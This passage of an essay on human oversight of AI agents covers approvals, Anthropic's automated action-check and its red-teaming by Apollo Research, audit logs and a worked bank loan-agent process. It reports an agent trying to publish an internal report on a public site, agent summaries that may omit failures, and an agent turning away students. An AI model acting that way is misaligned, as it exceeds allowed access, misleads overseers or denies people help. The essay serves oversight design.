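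An approval can also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. In a simulated bank, Deng and colleagues approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then used up part of the money, but the software still made the transfer in every such trial. Other approvals had no effect. After a pause, one widely available framework for building agents failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions.

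The language models did much better than the software around them. In the main test, the three models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. An organisation that tests only its model could therefore miss the most important faults, which are in the surrounding software.

### Automated checks

Automated checks can replace many of these approvals. The check Anthropic built for its programming agent examines each action before it runs and aims to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. It blocked many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

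In one case inside the company, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check stopped the agent and prompted the user to decide what to do.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) judges such checks by two error rates:

*miss rate = unauthorised actions approved ÷ all unauthorised actions*

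*false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions*

A check on an agent's actions can easily miss fewer bad actions if it blocks more acceptable ones, as when it blocks everything, and it can easily block fewer acceptable actions if it misses more bad ones. But checks improve when they have an explicit statement of what the agent may change, so the boundaries in a written agenda can help the checking software as well as the staff.

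Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its check, then strengthened the check. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary use should produce a different rate. The attacks also involved programming, and a check that recognises a dangerous command may be no help with a loan. The bakery's refusal would look to such a check like a polite email to the right address. The problem there is a contract that the agent never asked about, and nothing in the request would reveal it, just as nothing in the request revealed the problem in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues.

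Returning decisions to a person after three blocks also offers limited reassurance, because the most troublesome sessions then go to the method that did worse in Anthropic's own experiment. Someone who has just seen three blocks has more reason to be careful than a tester clicking through routine prompts, but may also be impatient to finish. Anthropic gives no figures for how well people judge these cases.

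When a harmful action gets past the check, no person has approved it, so nobody can be asked to explain the approval. The check's developer can still be held accountable for how it tested the check and what it told customers about the harmful actions it misses. The organisation that relied on the check can be held accountable for using it on this kind of work. An administrator who imposed the check on a whole company is more accountable than an individual who never changed the settings, because the administrator chose it and the individual only kept Anthropic's default.

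At the bank, the head of lending would be responsible for that choice. If she never found out how many bad refusals the check lets through, blaming the check for one would be no better an excuse than blaming the clerk who signed it. She would also need to find this out again for each new version of the agent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

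### Logs, identities and changes

After something goes wrong, the bank has to find out which agent acted and for whom. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping all the identities in one register. The log should also show whether the agent was acting independently or on an employee's behalf. People should generally not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, a junior clerk could use an agent to read files she isn't allowed to see.

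Existing identity systems make this difficult because they usually assume one person per account and work poorly for an agent that serves several employees or creates other agents to help it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for overseeing the whole chain of agents to whoever runs the software that coordinates them.

Organisations need to protect logs from deletion and make sure someone can use them. Agents produce far more records than people can read, so IMDA suggests concentrating on high-risk actions and setting alerts for events such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden file. An agent's summary is shorter than the log, but it may leave out a failure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with the raw log and occasionally giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to check whether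 it reports that it cannot do it.

An investigator who finds a fault must also be able to get it fixed. Baum and colleagues require that a change to the agenda reach the agent reliably, and soon enough for the next inspection to test it. IMDA would also start a review when the model, a tool or the business changes, or when performance drops. Replacing the agent's model would need a full review, while a small change of wording might need only a quick look. The bank could review changes to its data services in the same way, if its contracts require the providers to announce them.

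If an agent performs well, the *Singapore Consensus* allows an organisation to relax its approval requirements, so that the agent earns its autonomy. This is sensible, but a good record proves less than one might expect. Suppose that officers review 300 proposed refusals and find every one correct. If the agent were really wrong once in a hundred times, the chance of such a run would be:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

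A perfect record over 300 files makes an error rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but is only weak evidence against smaller rates. This inference holds only if the officers would have noticed a mistake and the next 300 applicants resemble the last 300. A new model or data source weakens the record as evidence for relaxing approvals, so the bank should bring the approvals back until it has tested the change.

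### A process for the loan agent

Suppose the bank's agent handles 4,000 small-business applications a year. It may approve loans under £50,000 on its own, but it can only propose a refusal. It proposes about 1,000 refusals a year, or four each working day. A loan officer spends 45 minutes on each, including a phone call to the applicant, and then decides.

| Who | What they control | What they answer for |
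|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | The agenda, the agent's permissions and whether it keeps running | The lending policy, the choice of agent and any pattern in the refusals |
| System developer | The software that enforces the limits, and the format of the logs | Failures of translation and compliance |
| Loan officer | The decision on each proposed refusal | Her own judgement, given the time and information she had |
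| Complaints officer | Reversing a refusal | A fresh decision and an explanation the applicant can use |
| Internal auditor | Planted files, test applications and comparisons of logs with the agenda | Whether the tests were honest and reached the board |

In the bakery's case, the agent would propose refusing the loan because the bakery's income is seasonal. The officer would see the accounts, the figure for similar firms and its source. She would phone the owner, hear about the hotel and approve the loan that afternoon. If she missed that "similar firms" now included supermarkets, the auditor's weekly test with ten invented bakeries should show that the agent had become stricter.

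The auditor reports to the board because the head of lending should not control the evidence about her own agenda. The complaints officer must have taken no part in the refusal. The bank should keep the complaints route open even if another officer's involvement in the refusal means UK law no longer treats it as automated.

This costs money. At £40 an hour, the officer's 750 hours come to £30,000 a year. On the earlier figures, the agent would wrongly refuse 20 sound firms a year, which would lose £9,000 each, so catching four of those mistakes would save the firms more than the reviews cost. But the bank pays for the reviews and makes only £1,500 on each extra loan. Even if the officer caught all 20, its gain would be:

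*20 × £1,500 = £30,000*

The bank would only just break even, and it would lose money if the officer missed a few. It may therefore need a legal duty or the prospect of liability before it adopts a process that is clearly worthwhile for everyone taken together.

### The illusion of control

A bank could also adopt the process only on paper, writing a thoughtful agenda and filing an inspection report every month while it goes on refusing the same firms. The documents could even make things worse, because a regulator who sees them may stop asking questions. Baum and colleagues reply that a real agenda contains reasons, that a real inspection looks for patterns across many decisions, and that the person in charge must answer to the people affected, whatever the files contain. They admit that these requirements only make the pretence easier to recognise.

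The tracking condition gives a better test, since the agent should respond when its reasons change. The auditor could run ten invented applications several times each, delete the line about signed contracts, and run them again. If firms with new contracts do equally well both times, the line has no effect, and the head of lending has less control than she thinks. The auditor can test the inspections similarly, by asking what they have changed. Twelve monthly reports without a revision would be suspicious at a bank whose customers and suppliers change constantly.

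One simple precaution can cover many unforeseen events if the harm comes from a recognisable kind of decision and there is time to act, though critics could also object that nobody can write instructions for events they have not foreseen. The head of lending did not need to foresee this particular hotel to require a phone call before any refusal.

Rules set in advance work much less well when harm builds up from small actions. None of the meetings the agent declined for the research leader would have met a sensible condition for asking her first. She could have limited how many students it turned away in a week, but only if she had already thought of students as being at risk. Otherwise she would find out at the next inspection, after some students had gone without supervision. How often she inspects therefore determines how long such a harm can continue, and an organisation that inspects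 once a year has very little control over it.

### What outsiders can check

There is little public evidence that these measures work. Companies reported their own successes for IMDA's framework, and they tended to measure savings. Dayos says its agent cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, and Cyber Sierra says its agents cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company says what share of mistakes its reviewers or automated checks caught. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes, and whether they can restore a safe state.

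Most large companies disclose even less. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks they acknowledged. Of the top 100, 32 acknowledged none. Only four acknowledged a loss of human agency, which included handing key decisions to AI, and none of the 21 financial companies among the 100 did. Although 71 of the 100 described some measure against AI risks, they rarely said which risk it addressed, so an outsider could not tell whether it was adequate.

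A bank may keep good controls private or publish principles that nobody follows, so its public reporting does not prove whether its controls are good. Compulsory reporting can still influence behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors after they had to start publishing the figures.

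An outside auditor can examine what a company does not publish, such as its logs, its history of changes and its reviewers' results on files planted to test them. To be useful, the auditor must be free to choose the files and run new tests, because an auditor who reads only what the company has prepared may certify its paperwork without finding out whether people are in effective control.

Reuters reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for such audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The commitments are voluntary and cover only six companies. A bank that built its loan agent on one of their models would still need its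 own auditor to check whether anyone phones applicants before refusing them.
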